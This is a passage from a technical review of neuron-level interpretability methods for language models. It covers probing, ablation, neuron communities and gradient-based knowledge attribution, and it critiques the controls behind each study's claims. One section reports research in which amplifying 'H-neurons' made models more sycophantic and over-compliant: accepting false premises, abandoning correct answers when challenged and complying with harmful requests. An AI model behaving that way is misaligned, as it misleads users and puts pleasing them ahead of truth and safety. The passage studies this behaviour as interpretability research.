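$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{|z_j|\,\lVert w_j \rVert_2}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

Here $z_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ the weights that carry it into the layer's output, and $h$ that output. Unlike the corpus-based scores, this measure accounts for the weights immediately after the neuron. It ignores what later layers do with the output and treats positive and negative activations alike, so Gao and colleagues' term for it, "causal efficacy", is too strong.

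The probe used this measure, averaged over the words of the answer itself, and learned to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones and from the surrounding text. The neurons with positive weights, called H-neurons, made up less than 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons in every model. Llama-3.1-8B had about nine.

A probe on these nine or so neurons correctly classified 70.1% of answers to TriviaQA questions, compared with 56.1% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. In all six models, probes on H-neurons were more accurate than probes on random neurons for general, web and biomedical questions. The same was true for questions about invented things, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where the H-neuron probe's accuracy was 43.1%, worse than guessing.

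Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that H-neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety.

The intervention goes beyond correlation, but it lacks an important control. The researchers compared H-neurons with random neurons for detection but describe no such comparison for the scaling. Tripling the activations of other neurons might also make a model less careful. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed, so the selection already favours neurons that can be suppressed without making the model worse at trivia.

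### The five-step check

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these findings. It proposed five checks for any claim that a probe has located a behaviour in a few neurons, and applied them to H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B.

In Gemma 3 4B, an L1 probe on TriviaQA gave non-zero weights to 9 of 348,160 neurons. It distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones with an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.811, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.974 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of web questions.

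Cavus and colleagues' results on the first two datasets can't be compared with the original ones, although they say theirs are higher. They subtract 0.5 from an AUROC, whereas the original gaps are differences in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. Cavus and colleagues also changed what the probe detects by counting a refusal as a wrong answer, whereas Gao and colleagues left out questions the model refused to answer. The new probe may therefore partly be detecting refusals.

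The first three checks test whether the probe could just as well have selected other neurons. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B. The TriviaQA figures come from a second run that selected ten neurons.

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | above about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
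| Overlap between selections on resampled data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| L1 selection also found among the top L2 neurons | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a closely related neuron that the probe did not select. The overlap in the second row is intersection over union, as in neuron search, so two sets of ten neurons with six in common would score 0.43. We would expect these results from L1 if H-neurons are like neurons A and B above.

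Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so they are not necessarily duplicates. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons correlate this strongly with another neuron. If nearly all do, the first check would raise a warning for almost any L1 probe on these activations. But the results of the three checks agree, and together they make it hard to defend the claim that these particular neurons are *the* hallucination neurons.

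Another check compares the neurons selected on different datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, though almost none would be expected by chance. The BioASQ and NQ-Open selections shared none, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Two probes can therefore detect related signals through entirely different neurons, so successful transfer doesn't show that they rely on the same mechanism.

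Probes can also do much worse on kinds of task they weren't trained on. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained probes on six kinds of task in five models with three to eight billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task used for training and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But their tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding flaws in code, where a "hallucination" is just a wrong answer. The tasks also differ in format as well as subject, which could explain part of the drop.

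### Does switching off H-neurons matter?

The remaining check is an intervention with random neurons as a control. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, doubled them, or switched off the same number of random neurons from the same layers, and measured accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
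|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

The figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that H-neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. On TriviaQA, switching off H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4. Only one point of the drop, or five questions in 500, could be specific to H-neurons.

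The reported significance test, McNemar's, doesn't address this difference. It compares two conditions on the same questions by counting the questions answered correctly in only one of them. Cavus and colleagues used it to compare suppression with the unchanged model, and found $p < 0.001$. That is good evidence that suppressing the H-neurons changed accuracy. To show that H-neurons matter more than others, they would have needed to test 0.472 against 0.482, preferably with many random sets to see how much the effect varies. The MedGemma result suggests that it varies a lot, because suppressing random neurons there raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the H-neurons' effect.

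Switching these neurons off also made the model less accurate, whereas we would expect it to become more accurate if they caused hallucinations. The model may have guessed less and refused more, which would lower its score because refusals count as wrong. This would fit Gao and colleagues' idea of over-compliance. But accuracy alone can't distinguish this explanation from general damage to the model, which Cavus and colleagues say they did not test for.

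When Vaddi and Vaddi set H-neurons to zero in three models, the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. They suggest that H-neurons are useful markers of hallucination but don't control it. This result doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance rather than factual accuracy. The evidence so far supports using H-neurons to detect factual errors but gives little reason to think they cause them.

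### The survey's ratings

The survey rightly calls probes global, in the sense that their weights summarise many examples. As with corpus-based methods, though, a probe is global only to the kind of data it was trained on. Probing is a form of neuron search, since it takes a concept as input and outputs a ranking of neurons.

The high rating for scalability fits linear probes well, since Cavus and colleagues trained one on all 348,160 neurons at once. It fits the Gaussian probe less well because the covariance matrix for each value grows with the square of the number of neurons. The matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries for BERT's 768 neurons, but would have about 61 billion for 348,160. Storing those entries at four bytes each would take over 240 gigabytes, and estimating them reliably would require far more text than anyone has labelled. A researcher could still use the Gaussian probe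 on a shortlist of neurons or on a few layers at a time.

Probes need labels, but people don't always have to write them. Dalvi and colleagues used automatic taggers, and Cavus and colleagues used software to compare answers with a key. This saves work, but the probe also learns any systematic mistakes in the labels.

The survey's "no" for causation is also correct. Dalvi and colleagues then switched off neurons in the translation model in the order of their part-of-speech ranking. They compared this with a second ranking, made without labels, which favoured neurons that behaved alike in separately trained models. Following the part-of-speech ranking hurt translation more than switching off the neurons at the bottom of the second ranking, but less than switching off those at the top. The neurons that best predicted parts of speech were therefore not the ones that mattered most for translation.

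## Ablation, or switching neurons off

In the previous sections, researchers used ablation to check neurons that another method had selected. They can also find neurons with ablation alone, by switching off each neuron in turn and recording the effect.

### Measuring the effect

Let $M$ be the intact model, and $M_{n \leftarrow a}$ the same model with neuron $n$ set to the value $a$. If $P$ is a measure of performance, such as average loss or accuracy, the effect of the ablation is

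$$\Delta = P(M_{n \leftarrow a}) - P(M)$$

Accuracy is easy to interpret but misses many changes. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, and ablation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. "Are" is still the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. To detect changes like this, researchers can compare the whole next-token distribution before ablation, $p$, with the one after it, $q$, using the KL divergence:

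$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and about 0.23 in this example. If the model was certain of one token before the ablation, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about one half, and 5 means that it fell below 1%. The measure doesn't show whether the change made the prediction better or worse.

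### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5 on singular nouns and 7 on plural ones. Setting it to zero removes the information about grammatical number. But the later layers never received a zero from this neuron in training, so they may produce nonsense. Setting the neuron to its mean, 6, is less drastic. A value from another input is always realistic, but it can be misleading. For example, giving the neuron a 7 on "boy" removes the information that the noun is singular and also marks it as plural.

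Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm done by a misleading or unnatural value "spoofing". Only deletion shows that the model was using what the neuron carried. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_{n \leftarrow a}(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

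Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the texts. No formula gives $a^*$, so the software starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. Because $a^*$ is the same for every text, it carries no information about any of them, so any extra damage from using zero instead must be spoofing.

Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They also tried a counterfactual value, taken from the same sentence with different names. Substituting this value changes little apart from the information the task depends on, but every test needs a suitable pair of sentences.

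| Replacement | Damage compared with the best constant | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.59 |
| Value from a random input | 5.6 times | 0.83 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.91 |

The middle column implies that about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component was spoofing. The last column shows that zeroing also ranks the components quite differently.

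These components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the figures may not hold for single neurons. Many feed-forward hidden units are close to zero on most tokens, so zero is a fairly natural value for one unit, though much less so for thousands at once.

Zero and the mean can also give opposite answers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied the vectors that pass between layers in LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model. At most four entries in the vectors for a text were enormous, with the largest about 10,000 times the median. The researchers changed only these entries, once, in an early layer:

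| Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect on it. The later layers evidently depend on a few activations being large, but those values hardly vary from text to text, so they carry almost no information about the text. Zeroing would make them look like the most important activations in the model, while mean ablation would make them look irrelevant. Both results are correct, but only mean ablation tests whether the values carry information, since a neuron that breaks the model when zeroed may be acting as a constant.

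### Two number units in an LSTM

The survey's example of ablation is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), in which Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They gave it the start of a sentence, such as "the boy near the cars", and compared the probabilities of "greets" and "greet". The network has to retain the information that the subject is singular even though the last noun is plural. They used 600 examples with different words for each version of each sentence type.

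They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Start of sentence | All units on | 776 off | 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
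| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boy | 100% | – | – |
| the boys | 100% | – | – |

Switching off unit 776 reduced accuracy only for plural subjects, and switching off unit 988 only for singular ones. Spoofing is therefore an unlikely explanation, since a value that disrupted the network would probably have reduced accuracy for both kinds of subject. The pattern also suggests that unit 988 normally contributes a value close to zero when the subject is plural. The main findings held when the researchers trained the network again from different random starting weights.

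The results depended heavily on the choice of sentences. On real sentences from a corpus, switching off unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but switching off unit 988 had no comparable effect. A researcher who used only those sentences would have missed unit 988.

Lakretz and colleagues then found that both number units stored the subject's number and held it until the verb. An LSTM cell holds its value when $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, as described for the quote-tracking cells. The units' output weights had opposite signs for singular and plural verb forms, so each unit could raise the probability of the matching form.

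Another unit, 1150, was active from the subject until the verb, when its activation dropped sharply. Its exceptionally strong connections to both number units pushed $f_t$ towards 1 and $i_t$ towards 0, which in effect kept those units from overwriting the subject's number with another noun's. The researchers found unit 1150 among units that helped a probe predict how deeply nested each word was. Switching off that whole group hurt accuracy on most of the sentences with a noun between the subject and verb, compared with 1,000 random groups of the same size. The combined evidence from ablation, activations and weights makes "number unit" one of the better-supported labels in this field.

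### Changing a translation

Researchers can also set a neuron to a value that should produce a particular output. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) did this in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, using LSTMs that translate from English. The encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, had 500 neurons in its top layer.

The researchers looked for the neurons whose activations at an English word best predicted a property of its translation, such as past or present tense. For each neuron, they calculated the average activation for each tense. Before the model started translating, they set the neuron to a value on the line through these two averages, sometimes far beyond them. Software then checked whether the translated word had the intended tense.

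In the English–Spanish model, changing one neuron turned the past tense into the present in 67% of cases (820 of 1,225) and the present into the past in 49%. Many of the remaining cases had no tense at all after the change. Number and gender were harder to change, with best success rates of 37% and 21%, each using five neurons. Changing more neurons didn't help. Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are spread more widely than tense.

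This is more informative than a drop in accuracy. Many changes would make a translation worse, but few would turn "apoyó" (supported) into "apoya" (supports) and leave the rest of the sentence intact. At the best setting for tense, translation quality fell by only about 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with a human translation. Erasing the 50 neurons that behaved most alike across separately trained models lowered the score by 15 to 20 points.

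However, some of the values were far outside an LSTM unit's output range of −1 to 1. The published examples use 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. A neuron that changes the tense at −20 may have little influence on tense at its normal values. Large values also damaged some translations. With the number neuron at 0.125, "the interested parties" became "La parte interesada", a correct singular, but at 0.5 it became "Gran útil" ("great useful").

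### Redundancy, and the number of runs

Lakretz and colleagues found no single unit that mattered for short sentences like "the boy greets". Yet the network got these right almost every time, so it must store the subject's number somewhere. They found ten more units in the second layer that tracked the number of the most recent noun. Switching off all ten lowered accuracy on the short sentences significantly more than switching off random groups of ten.

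A simple formula shows why single-neuron tests miss such units. Suppose neurons $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and the output depends on

$$m = \min(1,\; A + B)$$

Setting either neuron to zero leaves $m$ at 1, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero reduces $m$ to 0. The more copies of some information a network has, the less each copy seems to matter. A single-neuron test can therefore find neurons the model can't do without, but finding no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a neuron.

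Testing groups of neurons would solve this problem, but a large model has too many groups to test. The LSTM has 844,350 pairs of units, which is manageable. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, which form 105 billion pairs. At 100 runs per second, testing every neuron on one prompt would take 76 minutes, and testing every pair would take about 33 years. Testing just the single neurons on a thousand prompts would take 53 days.

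Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding the best group of neurons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Adding neurons one at a time, starting with the strongest, takes much less computation, but it fails in the example above, where no single neuron has any effect on its own. Researchers therefore need another way to propose groups, which they can then test with ablation.

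### Neuron communities

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B without choosing any concepts first. They started with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they used a gradient score to choose the five neurons in each layer that seemed most important for the next token. They left out the last two layers because the scores there were spread over too many neurons.

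Next, they connected neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict. For example, if two neurons are each in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts, they should coincide on about 1,000 prompts by chance, so coinciding on 2,000 would connect them. An algorithm then divided the resulting network into tightly connected groups, which the researchers call communities. They repeated this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were in the top five for more than 20% of prompts.

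They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. Let $S$ be a set of layers, $C$ a community, and $C_S$ its neurons in those layers. Let $p_x$ be the intact model's next-token distribution for prompt $x$. The three tests are

$$\mathrm{Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_x \parallel p_x^{-C_S}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Suff} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_x \parallel p_x^{C|S}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{LayerNec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_x \parallel p_x^{-S}\big)$$

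To test necessity, the researchers set the community's neurons to zero. To test sufficiency, they zeroed every other feed-forward neuron in the same layers, keeping only the community and the always-on neurons. To test layer necessity, they zeroed the community as well. This third test is needed because some layers hardly matter for some prompts. If the prediction survives without any of a layer's neurons, it will survive with any six of them, and every community would look sufficient. A community passes for a prompt if both necessity values are at least 0.7 and the sufficiency value is at most 0.2.

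One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose words that start with a vowel after "an". Without it, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 prompts that end in "an", chosen whether or not the community had passed on them:

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
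|---|---|
| The six in the community | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the community and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were enough to preserve most predictions almost exactly. Switching off six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The label also fits well in reverse, because 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed end in "an". Some of the exceptions among the 8,000 were set phrases like "to give you an", after which the model could predict "example" without the community.

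Oddly, removing six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all of them. This may be because the remaining neurons promote words that fit the meaning regardless of their first letter, and with the six gone, nothing suppresses words like "crucial".

The six neurons are "sufficient" only in a narrow sense, since they don't produce the right word without the other 26 layers and all of the attention parts, which were still working. Setting neurons to zero makes sufficiency harder to show and necessity easier. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that more components had to stay on to preserve performance when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their mean values. The sufficiency result for the six neurons is therefore quite strong. The necessity result would be more convincing with a second replacement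 value, although the random neurons, which were also zeroed, make it unlikely that spoofing explains the whole effect.

This community is also a clear case of redundancy. On 100 prompts where it passed, the researchers kept every possible subset of the six neurons and zeroed the others, along with the rest of the six layers except the always-on neurons:

| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
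|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| The one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

On its own, the neuron in layer 14 produces most of the community's effect, but the other five can replace it almost completely. Removing any one neuron makes almost no difference, so testing neurons one at a time would miss all six. In another community, however, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

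### How much the communities explain

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Passing means that the community accounts for the contribution of at least one layer, so these predictions are only partly explained. The share falls to 8.7% if a single community must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve.

Some of the 10.3% is also due to chance. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers. The shuffled communities passed the test on about 3% of prompts, compared with about 10% for the real ones. With thousands of communities and many sets of layers to try, some will pass on a given prompt without having any consistent role. A pass on one prompt is therefore weak evidence, much less convincing than passes by the same community on 20,000 prompts with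 the same last word.

A language model sorted the communities from one of the six settings into types. Those that complete common phrases, such as "each other", accounted for 31% of the prompts explained by the sorted communities. Another 20% involved suppressing a particular word, 19% formatting and 15% grammar. Retrieving facts and computing, including arithmetic, made up only 3%. The communities found so far mostly handle local patterns, so studying them explains less about how the model determines what is true.

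Some of the remaining 90% of prompts may also depend on small groups of neurons that the method missed, rather than on thousands of neurons. The researchers scored and changed neurons only at the last token, so they could not find a group that reads the "2" and "5" of "2+5=" at their own positions. At each setting, the algorithm put each neuron in only one community, although polysemantic neurons probably belong to several. The gradient score can miss important neurons, and there may have been too few prompts for rare behaviours. Some computations may also need more than 128 neurons. The data can't separate these explanations, so 10.3% is neither an upper limit on how much of the model small groups could explain nor a good estimate of it.

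### Specificity

A large effect on one task may mean that ablation damaged the model in general, rather than that the neurons are responsible for that task. If switching off some neurons ruins a model's French, the researcher also has to check its English and test whether switching off the same number of random neurons does as much harm.

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) switched off neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well the model wrote programs in five programming languages. They used activations and gradients to choose neurons that seemed specific to one language and others that seemed to serve all five. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of three attempts.

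| Neurons off | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| Go | 315 | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| Random | 315 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| Python | 4,656 | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Random | 4,656 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| Shared | 12,087 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 12,087 | 14.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

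Switching off the shared neurons, about 0.9% of the total, ended all code generation, and so did switching off a slightly larger set chosen by activation entropy (LAPE). Yin and colleagues take this to confirm that the neurons encode universal programming constructs. But this is the least informative result, because they measured only programming. A model that could no longer write a sentence of English would also score zero, and switching off the random neurons already cut the scores by 54% to 77%. Some of the shared neurons may also be like the massive activations, which must stay near their usual values for the model to work on any text. To support their claim, the researchers would need to show that the model could still do other tasks with the shared neurons switched off.

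The result for Go is much better evidence. Switching off 315 neurons reduced the Go score by almost 90%, while the Java, Python and JavaScript scores changed by about three points or less. The C++ score fell by nine points, but switching off 315 random neurons also lowered it by five. Differences of a few points are hard to interpret, since switching off the random neurons raised the Java score by four. The "Python" neurons, however, were almost as important for JavaScript as for Python, so the name is too narrow.

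Specificity can also be a matter of degree. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, selected 4,157 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were more active on texts with more of a story. They switched off the whole set, because testing each neuron separately would have taken too much computation. The more narrative a text was, the more the model's loss on it increased, with a rank correlation of 0.65 over 394 human-rated texts. For random sets of the same size, the correlation was 0.01.

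This is a good control, but part of the result follows from how the researchers chose the neurons. They selected neurons that were highly active on narrative texts, and removing an activation generally has a larger effect where the activation was high. Stories also contain more names, pronouns and past-tense verbs than explanations do. A fairer comparison would use random sets of neurons that are also more active on a particular kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing.

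### The survey's ratings

The survey classifies ablation as both local and global, which is reasonable because researchers can measure the effect on one prompt or average it over many. But an average can hide a neuron that matters only for a few sentences, as unit 988 shows. As with corpus-based methods and probes, a global result holds only for the kind of text the researchers used.

In ablation, researchers choose a set of neurons, a replacement value and some texts, and measure the size of an effect. The survey describes ablation less accurately, as a method that takes a concept or an output class as input and returns neurons. Ablation becomes a neuron search when researchers repeat it for every neuron and rank the results, as Lakretz and colleagues did. They specify the concept through their choice of texts and of the output to measure. Shilov and colleagues started without a concept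 and had to work out afterwards what each community does.

"Medium" is a fair rating for scalability, but it covers two very different cases. Testing a group of neurons on a prompt takes one extra run, whatever the group's size. Testing every neuron separately is practical for a small LSTM but takes a lot of compute for Llama-3.1-8B, and testing every pair is far too slow. Large studies now depend on a faster method to choose what to ablate, so they can miss neurons that method doesn't select.

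The survey also says that ablation needs no human in the loop. This is true of the runs, but people still choose the texts, the replacement value and the controls, and these choices can reverse the conclusion. Lakretz and colleagues had to construct sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, and they needed to know the correct verb, which is a kind of label. Shilov and colleagues avoided labels by comparing the model with its own intact output.

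The "yes" for causation is better supported here than for any other method so far, because ablation measures an effect directly. But it doesn't show what a neuron represents. The six neurons for "an" could all carry the same signal favouring words that start with a vowel. Or the one in layer 2 could detect that the last word was "an", and the one in layer 14 could use this to raise the probability of words like "essential". Removing all six would have the same effect in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to look at when each neuron is active and which words its output weights favour, as Lakretz and colleagues did for the number units.

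## Knowledge attribution by gradients

Scoring neurons by gradients avoids the separate model run that ablation requires for each neuron. The survey calls this approach knowledge attribution, after a study that used it to look for the neurons responsible for individual facts.

### Finding the neurons for a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward hidden units, or 36,864 neurons. They gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored the neurons at the position of the blank. Let $P(w_i)$ be the probability of the correct answer, "Dublin", when neuron $i$ has the value $w_i$, and let $\bar w_i$ be the neuron's actual activation. Its score is

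$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's value goes from zero to its actual activation, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. This is a version of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Averaging matters because the gradient at the actual activation can be close to zero even for an important neuron. If the model already assigns "Dublin" a probability near 1, a small change in activation has almost no effect, although removing the neuron might lower that probability.

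Software can't compute the integral exactly, so it takes the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i \approx \frac{\bar w_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar w_i\right)}{\partial w_i}$$

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. Some of these might respond to the prompt's grammar or wording rather than to the fact. To filter them out, the researchers repeated the search with about nine paraphrases per fact, on average, and kept only the neurons shared by most of them. They first required a neuron to appear for 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this cut-off in steps of five percentage points until a relation such as "capital of" averaged two to five neurons per fact.

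The search found 4.13 neurons per fact, but we can learn little about BERT from this number because Dai and colleagues had fixed its range in advance. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared only 0.09. When neurons were ranked by activation instead, facts with different relations shared 1.92, so high activation mostly selected neurons that are active on many kinds of prompt.

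### One neuron or a whole layer?

The formula, as written, changes one neuron while all the others keep their values. In that case the integral simplifies, because integrating a slope gives back the total change:

$$\bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$$

The right-hand side is the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero, which a researcher could measure with one extra run of the model instead of computing 20 gradients.

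Judging by its running time, the software almost certainly scales many neurons at once, most likely a layer at a time, rather than each one separately. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling each neuron separately would take 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million passes. That is half a million passes per second, which is not feasible for BERT on their hardware. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together would take 12 × 20 × 9, or 2,160 passes, which is about 160 per second.

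The scores in a layer then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, and each neuron's score is its share of that effect. In the redundant pair from the section on ablation, the output is $\min(1, a+b)$ and both neurons are 1. If both neurons were needed instead, the output would be $\max(0, a+b-1)$. In both cases, the output is 1 with both neurons on and 0 with both off.

| Score for each neuron | Either is enough: $\min(1, a+b)$ | Both are needed: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ |
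|---|---|---|
| Effect of zeroing it alone | 0 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient at the actual values | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, scaling it alone | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, scaling both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both neurons of the redundant pair rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores 0.5. (With only 20 steps, the result is 0.45 or 0.5, depending on how the software treats the corner.)

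Scaling neurons together finds redundant neurons that testing them one at a time would miss. But a neuron's score then doesn't predict the effect of switching off that neuron alone, which could be nothing or the loss of the whole output. Scaling one layer at a time can still miss neurons whose backups are in other layers, as with Llama's six neurons for "an".

### Suppressing and editing facts

When Dai and colleagues set the neurons they had identified for a fact to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31.17%. The same interventions on neurons chosen by activation lowered it by only 1.47% and 1.27%. These percentages are relative, so a 29% drop takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. The identified neurons clearly affect the answer, but in many cases the model would still give it with those neurons set to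 zero.

The neurons also responded to new text. Their average activation was 0.485 on sentences from the web that contained both parts of a fact, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. However, the blanked-out word also differs between the two sets, so a neuron that simply promotes the word "Dublin" could produce the same result. The published examples are some evidence against this. The neurons for Ireland's capital were much more active on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" (5.77) than on a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland (1.27).

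To change a fact, the researchers edited the neurons' output weights. Each neuron has an output vector $v_i$, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to its output. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one:

$$v_i' = v_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}}$$

After the edit, BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons had rates of 4.7% and 0%. Random neurons are a weak control because editing a neuron's output vector has no effect unless the neuron is active, and a random neuron may be barely active on the prompt. Editing other neurons that are just as active would be a fairer control. An edit like this can also work on any suitably active neuron, whether or not it held the original fact.

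The researchers also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero:

| Relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The effects were quite specific to the erased relation. But BERT predicted birthplaces poorly even before the erasure, with a perplexity of 1,450, so there was little knowledge to erase. For citizenship, which it predicted best, perplexity rose by only 37%.

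### Activation times gradient

Integrated gradients take many passes per prompt, which becomes expensive in large models. Many researchers now use a simpler score, the neuron's activation $h_i$ times the gradient at that activation:

$$A_i = h_i\, \frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}$$

Gradient attribution takes a single backward pass. Yamamoto and colleagues show that it estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron, assuming the slope stays constant.

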